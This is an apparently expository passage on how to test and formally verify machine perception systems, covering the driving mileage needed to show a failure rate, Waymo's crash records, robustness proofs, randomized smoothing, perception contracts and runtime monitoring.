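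### Using a detector's result

In a newsroom, a detector can help decide which files to investigate first. Suppose an editor thinks a video has a 20% chance of being forged and uses a detector that is right 78% of the time on both forged and genuine videos, like the best commercial one in Deepfake-Eval-2024. An alarm raises the chance to about 47%, and a clean result lowers it to about 7%. Neither result is strong enough to justify publishing a claim that the video is forged or genuine. The editor still has to look for the original and question the source.

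A court needs to know how much a detector's result should change the odds that a recording is forged, and that depends on how someone may have processed the recording. Suppose a detector with the error rates of the best team in the SAFE challenge finds nothing suspicious. If any forger would have left the sound unaltered, the odds of forgery fall to about a fifth of what they were, compared with about two thirds if a forger would have disguised the sound. An expert witness should therefore give error rates measured on recordings of similar language, length and quality, and shouldn't present a raw score such as 0.95 as a 95% probability of forgery.

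An automatic gate, which acts on the detector's score without human review, is fully exposed to the base-rate problem. If forged calls are only a tiny share of a company's calls, nearly all the calls it flags will be genuine, and blocking them would be intolerable. Forged calls are still a concern for many companies. In a Gartner survey reported by Help Net Security, 41% of corporate security chiefs reported at least one deepfake incident on an employee audio call in the previous 12 months. Instead of blocking flagged calls, a company could require a simple extra check, such as a callback, and require the same check for every large payment, even when the call isn't flagged.

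## How much testing a failure rate needs

A requirement that a pedestrian detector miss at most 1 person in 1,000 is useful only if someone can check it. The obvious method is to run the detector and count the people it misses. The rarer the permitted failure, the longer the test has to be, because even a system that doesn't meet the requirement will often get through a short test without failing.

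### The basic calculation

Suppose a system fails with probability *r* in each unit of use, such as a mile, a sentence or an encounter with a pedestrian. If failures are independent, the chance of *n* units without a failure is:

(1 − *r*)<sup>*n*</sup> ≈ *e*<sup>−*rn*</sup>

To claim with confidence *C* that failures are rarer than *r*, testers need this chance to be at most 1 − *C*, so that a system at the limit would rarely pass by luck. Solving for *n* gives:

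*n* ≥ −ln(1 − *C*) ÷ *r*

For 95% confidence, the failure-free test must last about three times the average interval between failures at the permitted rate, because −ln(0.05) is about 3.

*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a RAND report, applies this formula to driverless cars. The United States had 1.09 traffic deaths per 100 million miles driven in 2013. To show with 95% confidence that its driverless cars have no higher a death rate, a maker would need 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance.

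If a clinic allows its transcriber one dangerous error per 100,000 sentences, someone has to check about 300,000 sentences against the recordings and find no such error. At ten seconds each, that takes about 830 hours. The pedestrian detector needs 3,000 encounters without a miss. If a person steps into the car's path once in 1,000 hours, collecting those encounters takes 3 million hours of ordinary driving.

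These are minimums, and a single death raises the 275 million miles to about 435 million. Even a car with half the permitted death rate has only a 22% chance of passing the test, which requires 275 million miles without a death. Kalra and Paddock therefore also calculated that a car 20% safer than human drivers must travel more than 11 billion miles to have an 80% chance of proving, at 95% confidence, that it is safer. The same hundred cars would need 518 years to drive that far.

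Young (2020), in *Automated Driving System Safety*, claims that a much shorter test, of a few million miles, is enough to validate a "Vision Zero" target for fatal crashes for fleets in California, the United States as a whole and China. For Sweden, where human drivers already have very few fatal crashes, the figure is 1.9 billion miles. The lower figures can't come from applying the formula above to the American death rate, because a car exactly as dangerous as the average driver would have about a 95% chance of covering five million miles without a death. Such a short test needs a different criterion or further assumptions.

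### Where the assumptions fail

The formula requires that trials are independent, test conditions resemble those of use, the system does not change and testers can recognise every failure. All four conditions are hard to meet when testing perception systems.

At 30 frames a second, 300,000 video frames take less than three hours to record. If the frames were independent, an afternoon's driving could show that a detector gets fewer than 1 frame in 100,000 wrong. But a detector's errors come in runs, which statisticians correct for with an effective sample size:

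effective number = *n* ÷ (1 + (*m* − 1) × *ρ*)

Here *m* is the number of frames in each encounter and *ρ* is the correlation between errors in the same encounter. With 90 frames per encounter and a correlation of 0.9, the 300,000 frames provide about as much evidence as 3,700 independent ones. They can show only that the detector misjudges fewer than about 1 frame in 1,200.

Deaths are not fully independent either, because one crash can kill several people. The blog Driverless Future argues for counting fatal crashes instead, which raises the required test distance from 275 million miles to 291 million.

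A test that matches the conditions of use still gives little evidence about rare conditions. Suppose that 1% of a clinic's sentences come from patients whose speech is slurred after a stroke. A random sample of 300,000 sentences contains about 3,000 from these patients. If the transcriber makes no dangerous errors in the sample, the clinic can claim an error rate below 1 in 100,000 overall, but only below 1 in 1,000 for these patients.

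Retraining can change a model's response to any picture, so strictly, each software update restarts the count. Waymo's driverless taxis covered about 50 million miles in the three months to June 2026, according to Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles parcourus*. Even at that rate, the fleet would need more than 16 months to complete 275 million miles, and Waymo could not fix known faults in the software during that time without restarting the count.

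Testers also overlook failures. If the people checking transcripts notice only 80% of dangerous errors, the clinic needs 375,000 sentences instead of 300,000. Reference transcripts contain mistakes too. If 1 in 1,000 has a mistake that makes a correct output look dangerous, the test produces about 300 false failures, and someone has to listen to each of those recordings again. It is worse when the annotator and the system make the same mistake. For example, if an annotator and a detector both miss a person in dark clothes, the failure is not counted.

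Some requirements cannot be verified through ordinary use. Leahy, Asgari and colleagues (2024), in *Grand Challenges in the Verification of Autonomous Systems*, give the example of less than one accident per million hours on major highways in daylight. To show that it meets this limit, one car would need to drive continuously for about 340 years without an accident. They point out that collecting the data this way means operating unverified systems for a long time. They recommend turning the overall limit into requirements on the system's parts, as a hazard analysis does.

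### Shorter tests and what they assume

Testers can stage encounters instead of waiting for them. They can slide a dummy out from behind a parked van a hundred times a day, so 3,000 encounters take a month. The result applies to real streets only if the staged encounters resemble real ones and the list of scenarios is reasonably complete. Staged crossings at crosswalks would not have exposed the flaw in Uber's software, which did not account for people crossing elsewhere.

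Simulation makes the encounters even easier to produce. A program renders pictures of an artificial street, or adds computed echoes and noise to clean speech. It also supplies the correct answer, such as where a pedestrian is, because it created the input. Borg and colleagues recommended simulated test cases for cars with learned perception in 2018. However, the system must fail on the artificial input where it would fail on the real one, and a detector may respond to details of texture or sensor noise that the renderer gets wrong.

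Two examples give some evidence of such gaps. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot that uses a camera and an arm to grasp space debris. Engineers wrote 20 requirements for it, including how it should choose a grasping point and avoid collisions, and tested it in simulation and on physical equipment. Some requirements that looked satisfied in simulation ran into the limits of the real hardware. Similarly, replay detectors trained mostly on audio from simulated rooms did badly on the real-room recordings in ASVspoof 2021.

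Neither case shows how well rendered streets predict a pedestrian detector's failures. To measure this, engineers would have to film real scenes, rebuild each one in the simulator and compare the detector's results scene by scene. If its failures on the real and rebuilt scenes overlap no more than chance would produce, the simulator can't help anyone find the detector's weaknesses, even if the detector fails on 5% of the scenes in each set. The comparison is hardest for rare failures, because engineers have few real ones to rebuild.

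Simulation becomes much more efficient with importance sampling, in which testers deliberately run rare conditions too often and then correct for it. Each failure counts with a weight:

estimated failure rate = (1 ÷ *N*) × sum over failures of (*p* ÷ *q*)

*N* is the number of simulated encounters, *p* is how often the condition occurs in use, and *q* is how often it occurs in the test. Suppose severe glare affects 1 encounter in 10,000, and the detector misses 1 person in 100 in glare and nobody otherwise. Its true miss rate is 1 in a million, so testers would need about 10 million ordinary encounters to see ten misses. If they put glare in half of the simulated encounters, they can expect ten misses in 2,000 encounters. Each miss has a weight of 0.0001 ÷ 0.5 = 0.0002, and the formula gives 10 × 0.0002 ÷ 2,000, which is again 1 in a million.

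The saving depends on knowing *p*. If severe glare really affects 1 encounter in 1,000, the true miss rate is ten times the estimate. If the detector also fails on wet cobblestones at night, and the simulator has none, the estimate leaves out those misses. Leahy and colleagues point out that designers cannot model parts of the environment they don't know about.

Evidence from an earlier version can also shorten a test. Suppose the previous software drove 200 million miles without a death, and engineers judge that half of this experience applies to the new version. In a simple Bayesian calculation, which combines earlier evidence with new data, they can subtract 100 million miles from the 275 million. Because the share that applies is a judgement, a manufacturer in a hurry will be tempted to set it too high.

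Testing gives results sooner for milder incidents because they are more common. Americans had 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles in the year Kalra and Paddock used, so 3.9 million miles without an injury would show that a car does no worse. To draw conclusions about deaths from the injury rate, however, an engineer has to assume that the car has about as many injuries per death as human drivers do, roughly 71. A driverless car may hardly ever cause the minor rear-end collisions that distracted drivers do, yet fail to detect someone lying on a dark road, so a low injury rate would not guarantee a low death rate.

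### Waymo's driverless miles

The largest public record of driverless cars comes from Waymo itself. By the end of June 2026, its taxis had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in and around Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. The table gives crashes per million miles, regardless of who was at fault.

| Outcome | Waymo | Human drivers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
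| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| Airbag opened in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |

Waymo counts its own crashes from the reports it must file with NHTSA. It calculates crash rates for human drivers from police reports and mileage in the same areas, leaves out freeways, and gives more weight to the districts where its taxis drive most. It also adjusts the human injury crash rate upward because drivers fail to report an estimated 32% of injury crashes. Without that adjustment, Waymo's injury crash rate would still be about 74% lower than the human rate, instead of 82% lower.

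The first row is based on about 3 serious crashes, compared with the 58 that Waymo would expect from human drivers. Chance alone is very unlikely to explain such a difference. But Clubic notes that Waymo still has too few miles to analyse fatal crashes separately. At the national rate of 2013, human drivers would have had only about three deaths in 271 million miles. Arizona Daily Star's *Data* describes a fatal crash from September 2025, in which a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo taxi, fell, and was hit by another car.

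*Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) is an independent check by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), the research body of American car insurers. The researchers read descriptions of 736 crashes involving driverless or supervised automated cars and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each one to the police. In about 50 million driverless miles up to the end of 2024, Waymo had 64 crashes that met this standard. Its rate of 1.28 per million miles was 68% lower than the 4.06 for human drivers (95% confidence interval 60% to 75%). The results varied by city, from 76% fewer crashes in Phoenix to 3% more in Austin, where Waymo had driven very little.

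The human benchmark is less certain than the percentages suggest. In San Francisco, Waymo puts the human rate of injury crashes at 6.71 per million miles, while Teoh and colleagues, who used the whole urban area and did not correct for unreported crashes, put it at 1.27. They also counted fewer injury crashes for Waymo, so both comparisons still favour Waymo, by 90% and 76%. But combining the benchmark from one study with Waymo's crashes from the other could make the advantage look much larger or much smaller.

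Critics mostly question what the comparison means. Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) reports the objection that Waymo compares new cars full of expensive sensors with an average fleet that includes old cars and distracted drivers, so the figures mainly show the value of automatic emergency braking. Phil Koopman, a safety specialist at Carnegie Mellon University, warned that such dashboards can serve as public relations and play down unusual cases and minor incidents. Waymo replies that it aims to measure the effect on present-day traffic, and that separate work with the insurer Swiss Re compares its taxis with the newest human-driven cars.

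Teoh and colleagues accept the average driver as a useful baseline but add that beating it does not make a car "safe". They found that nearly half of the Waymo cars in their 64 crashes were empty, which lowers the injury rate because fewer people could be hurt. In IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), the institute's president, David Harkey, calls the cars safer than human drivers "on a limited scale". That seems right for the streets and years in the data. The record can't be extended to snow or freeways, and Waymo paused its freeway service in May 2026 to improve how its cars handle construction sites. The Arizona Daily Star found no crash at such a site in the federal data for Phoenix, so no one could have found the problem there from crash counts alone.

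Before releasing new software, Waymo uses a safety case to decide whether it is safe enough, and treats this crash record as a later check.

### A safe car is weak evidence about its perception

Crash rates describe the whole vehicle. Waymo's cars also depend on detailed maps, several kinds of sensor, cautious planning software and people who can assist remotely. If a camera misses a pedestrian but the lidar detects her, the car brakes and the crash statistics don't record the camera's error. They also don't record an error if every sensor misses her but she steps back onto the pavement.

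Most crashes give little information about perception either. Teoh and colleagues judged that the Waymo car was the main contributor in 5 of the 64 crashes and possibly in another 5. The Waymo car was standing still in 28 of the 64. A manufacturer that put the same camera software into a car without lidar could not claim Waymo's crash rate for it. The manufacturer would have to compare the software's reports with what was on the road in each encounter, and would again face the problem of imperfect labels.

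### General models have no agreed conditions of use

Nobody can say what a representative sample of requests would be for a general model that accepts pictures and sound, whereas a taxi company can at least draw a random sample of its trips. One user photographs a rash, another photographs a lease, and a third plays a recording of a rattling engine. The mix changes whenever the model improves or a new app adopts it, so a failure rate measured on last month's requests may not hold next month.

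An average failure rate can hide failures in rare uses. Suppose 1 picture in 10,000 shows a wild mushroom that someone wants to eat. A random sample of 300,000 pictures would contain about 30 of them. If the model makes no dangerous mistakes on those 30, a tester can claim with 95% confidence only that it makes a dangerous mistake on fewer than about 1 in 10 such pictures. Checking the answers also requires a mushroom expert, and pictures of rashes, leases and engines require other experts.

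A buyer can avoid much of this by limiting the model to a specific use. A hospital that wants a general model only to read the display of one type of infusion pump can list the lighting, camera angles and screen states that occur on its wards. It can then collect 3,000 independent pictures that match how often those conditions occur and, if the model reads them all correctly, claim an error rate below 1 in 1,000 for that task. The claim no longer holds once the provider changes the model, so the hospital's contract should require notice of every update and time to repeat the test.

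## What can be proved about a perception system

Tests only sample a system's behaviour, whereas a proof can cover infinitely many cases at once. Engineers can prove that a sorting program works for every list, including lists that nobody will ever enter. For the pedestrian detector, the theorem would have to read roughly as follows:

*In every scene in the operational domain with a person 35 metres ahead, the detector reports the person within half a second.*

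A proof that a person detector works requires mathematical definitions of both the detector and the scenes that contain a person. The detector is easy to define because after training it is a fixed formula, though a very long one. Engineers have no mathematical definition of the scenes, which is why they train detectors on examples.

Leahy and colleagues point out that engineers often verify a model of a system instead of the system itself. Their example is a rule that a machine must stop at least ten feet from any pedestrian it sees. The rule involves what the sensors register, what the software decides and how the machine moves, and each needs its own kind of mathematical description. Engineers may prove something within one description and still be unable to connect that proof to the next.

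Researchers have therefore proved narrower things. They can check whether a system's reports are consistent with each other, prove that tiny changes to a known picture do not change its label, or assume a limit on perception errors and prove that the car can tolerate errors within that limit.

### A requirement written in logic

Temporal logic is a formal language for statements about how things change over time. *Formalizing and Evaluating Requirements of Perception Systems for Automated Vehicles* (Hekmatnejad, Hoxha and colleagues, 2022) introduced a version for perception called Spatio-Temporal Perception Logic (STPL). Its formulas refer to the objects a system reports in each video frame, including their labels, confidence scores and outlines. A program checks whether a recording satisfies a formula.

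One of their requirements is that an object must not vanish just after it appears. The system gives each object a number, and the number of a new object has to be present in the next two frames if they come within a second. With one part abbreviated, the formula is:

□ ∀*a*@*x*. ( new(*a*) ⇒ □ ( (*τ* − *x* ≤ 1 ∧ *F* − *x* ≤ 2) ⇒ ∃*b*. (*a* = *b*) ) )

The formula applies in every frame (□) to each object *a* (∀), with that frame labelled *x*. If *a* is new, meaning that nothing in the previous frame had its number, then (⇒) every frame from *x* onward that is at most one second and (∧) at most two frames later must contain (∃) an object *b* with the same number as *a*.

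Hekmatnejad and colleagues checked this formula on six frames from KITTI, a public collection of driving recordings. They used the output of the SqueezeDet detector and added the object numbers by hand. In the first frame, a pedestrian on the right is number 4. In the next frame, 0.04 seconds later, a pedestrian in almost the same place is number 3 and nothing is number 4, so the recording violates the requirement.

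A second formula requires a system to label each new object within one second and keep that label until the object disappears. The same recording violates this formula too, because a label changes from cyclist to pedestrian in the third frame. The Uber car in Tempe, which kept reclassifying Elaine Herzberg, would also have violated it. Engineers can relax the rule if it is too strict for a detector, for example by requiring the right label in four frames out of five.

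Many such checks can be done without knowing the correct answers. For example, an object that leaves the picture on the right must not reappear on the left a moment later, and a box labeled as a car must contain at least one lidar point. The researchers also used the method to find inconsistencies in KITTI's human-made labels. Checking an arbitrary STPL formula can take an impractical amount of computation, but they identified a restricted class of formulas that a program can check efficiently.

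STPL can't express that an object really is a pedestrian. In a formula, "pedestrian" is only the label in the data, so a detector that consistently labels every pedestrian as a car satisfies both formulas. A detector that reports nothing also satisfies them, because they apply only to objects it has reported. Engineers can add the correct answers to the data and write formulas that compare them with the reports, but somebody has to supply those answers. The result also applies only to the recording that the program checked.

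### Proofs about small changes to a picture

Verifiers, which are programs that try to prove properties of a network, avoid the missing definition of a pedestrian by starting from a picture that a person has already labelled. The property they usually try to prove is local robustness. For a picture *x*₀ with the correct label *y*, it is:

score<sub>*y*</sub>(*x*) > score<sub>*j*</sub>(*x*), for every other label *j* and every picture *x* within ε of *x*₀

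Here "within ε" means that no colour value differs by more than ε. A proof of local robustness rules out every attack within ε on that picture, including attacks nobody has invented yet.

A verifier can't try all the pictures within ε, so it works with ranges. Suppose that an input value *x* can lie anywhere from −1 to 1, and that the first layer of a network computes *x* + 2 and *x* + 1. The verifier records ranges of 1 to 3 and 0 to 2. If the next layer subtracts the second value from the first, these ranges allow any result from 1 − 2 = −1 to 3 − 0 = 3. The result is actually always 1, because both values come from the same *x*. If the label is correct whenever the result is positive, the verifier fails to prove that the label is correct, even though it is. In a deep network, this overestimate of the range grows from layer to layer.

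Better verifiers record how each value depends on the input, so that *x* cancels out in the example. That doesn't fully solve the problem, because many networks contain units called ReLUs, which pass on positive values and replace negative ones with zero. If a unit's range includes both positive and negative values, the verifier can examine the two cases separately, but each such unit can double the number of cases, so fifty of them can produce about 10<sup>15</sup>.

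Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) proved in *Reluplex* that the exact problem is NP-complete for networks of this kind. Anyone can quickly check whether a proposed change is harmful by running the network on the changed input, but no known method can quickly find a harmful change, or rule one out, in every case. They showed that these networks can encode a type of logic puzzle known to be hard, so a verifier that was always fast could also solve every puzzle of that type quickly.

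Verifiers still do well on many networks, and their developers compare them in a yearly competition. The 2022 edition included VGG-16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters, according to *The Third International Verification of Neural Networks Competition* (Müller, Brix and colleagues, 2022). Some VGG-16 problems allowed only one pixel to change, while others allowed all of them to. Most other image networks in the competition had at most a few million parameters. The 2023 edition added small transformers, but the general models behind chat assistants use much larger ones, often with many billions of parameters.

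Developers can also train a network to be easy to verify. De Palma, Bunel and colleagues did this for the small images of CIFAR-10 in *Expressive Losses for Verified Robustness via Convex Combinations* (2024). They proved that about 63% of test pictures kept their correct label when each pixel value could change by up to 2/255, and about 35% when it could change by up to 8/255. The best network in the RobustBench ranking withstands known attacks of that larger size on about 75% of pictures. The gap of about 40 percentage points shows how much measured robustness a developer currently gives up to have a proof. It doesn't mean that attackers could defeat another 40% of pictures, because the two figures come from different networks.

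Verifiers can handle some larger changes if a few numbers can describe them. For example, *Certifying Geometric Robustness of Neural Networks* (Balunović, Baader and colleagues, 2019) covers rotating, shifting and brightening a picture. Fog is harder because its effect on each pixel depends on the distance to whatever that pixel shows.

All these proofs also concern particular pictures, which a car's camera will never record exactly again. A manufacturer that proves local robustness for 9,000 of 10,000 test pictures can estimate how often the property holds on similar pictures. It has no proof for the next frame unless it runs the verifier on that frame, and even then it doesn't know the correct label.

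### Voting over noisy copies

Randomized smoothing works for much larger networks because it treats them as black boxes. The program makes many copies of a picture, adds random noise to every colour value in each copy, classifies all the copies and reports the most common label.

In *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) proved how large a change this majority vote can withstand. Let *p*<sub>A</sub> be the probability that a noisy copy gets the winning label and *p*<sub>B</sub> the probability that it gets the runner-up. If the noise has a standard deviation of σ, the winning label stays the same for every change smaller than

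*R* = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(*p*<sub>A</sub>) − Φ⁻¹(*p*<sub>B</sub>))

Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve. *R* is the limit on the overall size of the change, measured as the square root of the sum of its squared components.

The worst case for the vote is a flat boundary between two labels. If 99% of the noisy copies fall on the correct side of a flat boundary, the original picture is 2.33 standard deviations of the noise away from it. An attacker has to move the picture that far before the copies split evenly, and at least that far if the boundary has any other shape.

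Suppose colour values run from 0 to 1, with σ = 0.5, *p*<sub>A</sub> = 0.99 and *p*<sub>B</sub> = 0.01. Then *R* = 0.25 × (2.33 + 2.33) ≈ 1.16. If an attacker changes all 150,528 values of a 224 by 224 colour picture equally, the guarantee covers changes of up to 1.16 ÷ √150,528 ≈ 0.003 per value. On a scale of 0 to 255, that is about 0.8, less than the smallest step an ordinary image file can store.

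If an attacker concentrates the change on a patch of 20 by 20 pixels, this certificate covers changes of up to about 9 levels in each value there. A printed sticker changes the values far more, so the certificate would not cover stickers on a stop sign.

Certified accuracy is the share of test pictures that a system classifies correctly and for which *R* is at least a given size. Later work raised this share considerably by removing the noise from each copy before classifying it. Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022) did this in *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!* with an existing image generator and an existing classifier. *DensePure* (Xiao, Chen and colleagues, 2022) repeats the noise removal several times and takes a vote, which needs more computation. The table gives certified accuracy on ImageNet in per cent.

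| Work | *R* of at least 0.5 | *R* of at least 1.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Cohen and colleagues | 49 | 37 |
| Carlini and colleagues | 71 | 54 |
| Xiao and colleagues | 78 | 67 |

These figures are impressive for a task with 1,000 categories, but a change of 0.5 spread evenly over the picture is only a third of a grey level per value. Certification also takes a lot of computation. Cohen and colleagues classified 100,000 noisy copies of each picture to estimate the probabilities, and accepted a 0.1% chance that a certificate was wrong. A car certifying 30 frames a second this way would have to classify 3 million copies every second.

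Much less has been proved about systems that interpret sound. *Scalable Polyhedral Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks* (Ryou, Chen and colleagues, 2021) passed bounds through networks that recognise single spoken words. Korzh, Karimov and colleagues (2024) adapted smoothing to speaker recognition in *Certification of Speaker Recognition Models to Additive Perturbations*. Such a certificate would protect the bank only against slightly altered recordings.

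Full transcription is harder, because noisy copies of a sentence may give dozens of different transcripts with no majority. In *Sequential Randomized Smoothing for Adversarially Robust Speech Recognition*, Olivier and Raj (2021) combined the transcripts word by word. They tested this method against attacks and found it robust to inaudible ones, but these tests are useful evidence rather than a certificate. No practical certificate seems to exist yet for the transcripts of a large speech recogniser.

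### Perception contracts

A car can be safe with imperfect perception if its controller can cope with the errors. The wet-road car from the earlier hazard analysis has to react to a person 35 metres ahead. If it brakes whenever the reported distance is 40 metres or less, and that distance is never more than 5 metres too long, it always reacts in time. If the detector misses a person, it reports no distance, so the 5-metre limit on error is not met.

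Such a limit on perception errors is called a perception contract. Miao, Darir and Mitra (2026), in *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety*, define it for a set *R* of states in which the car is safe and can remain so. For each true state *x*, the contract *M*(*x*) lists the reports that are accurate enough. It has to satisfy two conditions, given here in slightly simplified notation:

conformance: *h*(*x*, *e*) is in *M*(*x*), for every *x* in *R* and every environment *e* considered

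correctness: *f*(*x*, *g*(*y*)) is in *R*, for every *x* in *R* and every report *y* in *M*(*x*)

Here *h* is the perception system, *g* is the controller that turns a report into steering and braking, and *f* gives the car's next state. If the car starts in *R*, conformance ensures that the first report is accurate enough, and correctness ensures that the car is still in *R* one step later. The same argument applies to every later step, so the car stays in *R*.

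Engineers can prove correctness from the car's equations of motion without mentioning pixels. Conformance concerns the camera and the network, so engineers have to check it with data. Earlier researchers used contracts this way to verify lane keeping, drone landings and formation flight.

Miao and colleagues used a contract to correct perception while the car is driving. The car's true state is unknown, so their method finds the set of states that could have produced the perception system's output. The controller then acts as if the riskiest of these states were the true one. For example, if the camera system estimates that another car is 30 metres ahead, but the true distance could be anything from 22 to 34 metres, the controller acts as if it were 22.

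They proved that this keeps the car in *R* if conformance holds and any action that is safe in a riskier state is also safe in a less risky one. To meet the second condition, they chose the risk formula by trial and error.

Miao and colleagues tested a cruise-control system in the driving simulator CARLA. The system relied on two widely used networks, YOLO and LaneNet, to stay in its lane and keep its distance from the vehicle ahead. The researchers combined three roads, six kinds of weather and three controllers into 54 scenarios. All 54 ended safely when the system had perfect perception. With the networks, the nine scenarios in clear weather ended safely, but all 45 in fog and rain ended in a collision or with the car out of its lane.

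Correction made 33 of those 45 drives safe, and these 33 took only 2.8% longer on average. In the logs of the other 12, the true state was sometimes outside the set the method had computed, so conformance had failed. The researchers had trained another network on about 5,000 examples to estimate these sets. On new data, the sets included the true state 91.2% of the time, but the theorem requires them to include it every time.

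The consequences of a failure also depended on the rest of the car. Nine of the 12 unsafe drives used the same controller, and another controller had no unsafe drives.

### Guarantees that hold with a stated probability

A weaker guarantee allows perception errors to exceed their limit occasionally. *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction* (Geng, Waite and colleagues, 2025) sets error limits from recorded drives using conformal prediction, a statistical method for choosing a limit that a new error will stay within with at least a chosen probability. It then computes every state the vehicle could reach if its perception errors stayed within the limits. If none of those states is a collision, the vehicle is safe with at least the chosen probability.

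A single limit for the whole drive would have to allow for the places where perception is worst. In the study, for example, the errors of a racing car were concentrated near a corner. Geng and colleagues therefore divided the vehicle's possible states into regions and gave each its own limit. Each region *i* has a probability α<sub>*i*</sub> that the error exceeds its limit there at some point in the drive. If these probabilities add up to α, then

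P(the vehicle stays within the computed states for the whole drive) ≥ 1 − α

The researchers set α to 5% and tested two systems. The first was Mountain Car, a standard exercise for learning programs in which a car with a weak engine has to climb out of a valley by rocking back and forth. A network estimates the car's position from pictures, which the researchers blurred. The second was a one-tenth-scale racing car that takes a corner using lidar. The table compares their method with an earlier one whose limits depend on time instead of position. For each method, it uses the version that gave the smallest range of computed states.

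| | Mountain Car, by region | Mountain Car, by time | Racing car, by region | Racing car, by time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total size of the computed states | 4.36 | 5.51 | 2.456 m² | 2.469 m² |
| Test drives with errors within the limits | 95.2% | 94.2% | 97.5% | 94.6% |
| Smallest proven distance from a wall | – | – | 21.0 cm | 19.8 cm |
| Computing time | 256 hours | 48 hours | 213 hours | 196 hours |

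Smaller values are better in the first row, because a larger set of possible states is more likely to include a collision. The improvement is clear for Mountain Car and slight for the racing car. Geng and colleagues needed about nine days of computation to verify 50 steps, or five seconds, of the racing car's driving.

The guarantee assumes that engineers know the equations of motion, that the controller doesn't change, and that drives are independent and come from the same distribution as the recorded ones. A new controller would take the vehicle through different states, so engineers would need new recordings. In Mountain Car, the method coped with blurred pictures unlike those in the network's training because the recordings used to set the limits included the blur. The guarantee would not cover a camera that became blurrier after the recordings were made.

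A 5% chance of leaving the proven states is also far too high for driving on a street. To get an error limit that the perception system exceeds in at most 1 drive in 1,000, engineers need at least 999 recorded drives, or 6,999 if they divide that probability equally among seven regions. Even with a proof, a very low permitted failure rate therefore still requires large amounts of test data.

These methods also do not transfer easily to the clinic, because no equation describes what a doctor does after reading a transcript. Engineers can still prove things about the ordinary software around the transcriber, for example that the program storing transcripts never deletes an "inaudible" mark.

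### From the proof to a safe car

A manufacturer with a closed-loop proof might argue as follows:

1. In the model, the car never hits anyone while its perception errors stay within the limit.
2. The real car moves as the model predicts.
3. Perception errors stay within the limit on the road.
4. Therefore the real car never hits anyone.

Li, Faghfoorian and Ruchkin (2025) explain in *What Does It Take to Get Guarantees?* that a guarantee about a model becomes a guarantee about a real system only if the assumptions connecting the two are true. They collected 423 assumptions and 321 guarantees from 104 papers published between 2014 and 2024 on software-controlled machines.

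The claim about the model is the best supported, since it is the part that someone has proved. It can still fail, for example because verifiers often assume exact arithmetic, whereas computers round. In *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, Jia and Rinard (2021) used this difference to find images that fooled networks a verifier had certified as robust.

The proof may also leave out a relevant harm. In the cruise-control study, "unsafe" meant leaving the lane or hitting the vehicle ahead, so the theorem could hold even if the car ran over a pedestrian. Many safety guarantees in the survey by Li and colleagues also hold only if the system starts in one of a specified set of states.

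Engineers know how to check whether the real car moves as predicted by measuring it on a test track, but the results depend on conditions. The equations for the racing car leave out tyre slip. In the wet-road example, the car needs 24 metres to brake from 50 kilometres an hour. On ice that let it slow by only 1 metre per second squared, it would need 96 metres, so it would hit a person 35 metres ahead even if the perception system reported them correctly.

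The assumption about perception errors is the weakest. It failed in the 12 scenarios that Miao and colleagues could not correct, and Geng and colleagues guaranteed it for only 95% of drives like the recorded ones. It also brings back the original difficulty, because engineers can measure perception errors only by comparing the system's report with a record of what was really on the road.

Researchers often say little about this assumption. When Li and colleagues labelled the assumptions in their survey by subject, 53.8% of the labels concerned how the system was modelled and only 8.5% concerned sensing or perception. Assumptions about perception made up a smaller share of those behind safety guarantees than of those behind performance guarantees. Authors also rarely stated assumptions specific to neural networks.

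The survey covers published papers with explicit guarantees, and Li and colleagues say this selection probably over-represents work on modelling. Some authors may have omitted assumptions for lack of space, but a reader who can't find the assumption about perception can't tell whether a guarantee applies to a particular car.

Li and colleagues recommend that authors state the limits on sensor noise, delay and missing data, and the lowest detection rate, on which the guarantee depends. Authors should also show how the guarantee weakens as these conditions worsen. For example, if the reported distance can be 8 metres too long instead of 5, the car that brakes at a reported 40 metres may not react until the person is 32 metres away, which is 3 metres too late.

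Defenders of such proofs can reply that a conditional guarantee is valuable because it identifies the assumption to monitor. In the cruise-control study, the theorem depended on conformance, so Miao and colleagues knew to look for violations of conformance in the logs of the 12 unsafe drives, and they found them. Without a theorem, investigators would have to search the whole system for the cause of a crash. The manufacturer can also divide the work, with one team responsible for the braking proof and another for keeping distance errors below 5 metres.

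This defence is strongest where someone can check the assumption in time to act. Miao and colleagues could compare each report with the truth because the simulator supplied it. On a road, the true distance to a pedestrian isn't available, so the car can only look for indirect signs of error, such as a disagreement between camera and radar. Other assumptions are easy to check. Li and colleagues cite a safety proof that assumes at most a fixed number of missing measurements in any window of a given length, and the car can detect a violation by counting them.

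## Recognising unreliable output during operation

A perception system that cannot always be right should show when it may be wrong, early enough for a person or a machine to act. Kshirsagar argues that confident errors are more dangerous than abstentions. For the pedestrian detector, the requirement might read as follows, with invented figures:

*In 99% of the encounters in which the detector would report a person too late, a runtime monitor must signal the problem while the car can still stop. The monitor may raise at most one false alarm in 100 hours of driving.*

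A runtime monitor is a component that watches a perception system in use and signals when nobody should rely on its reports.

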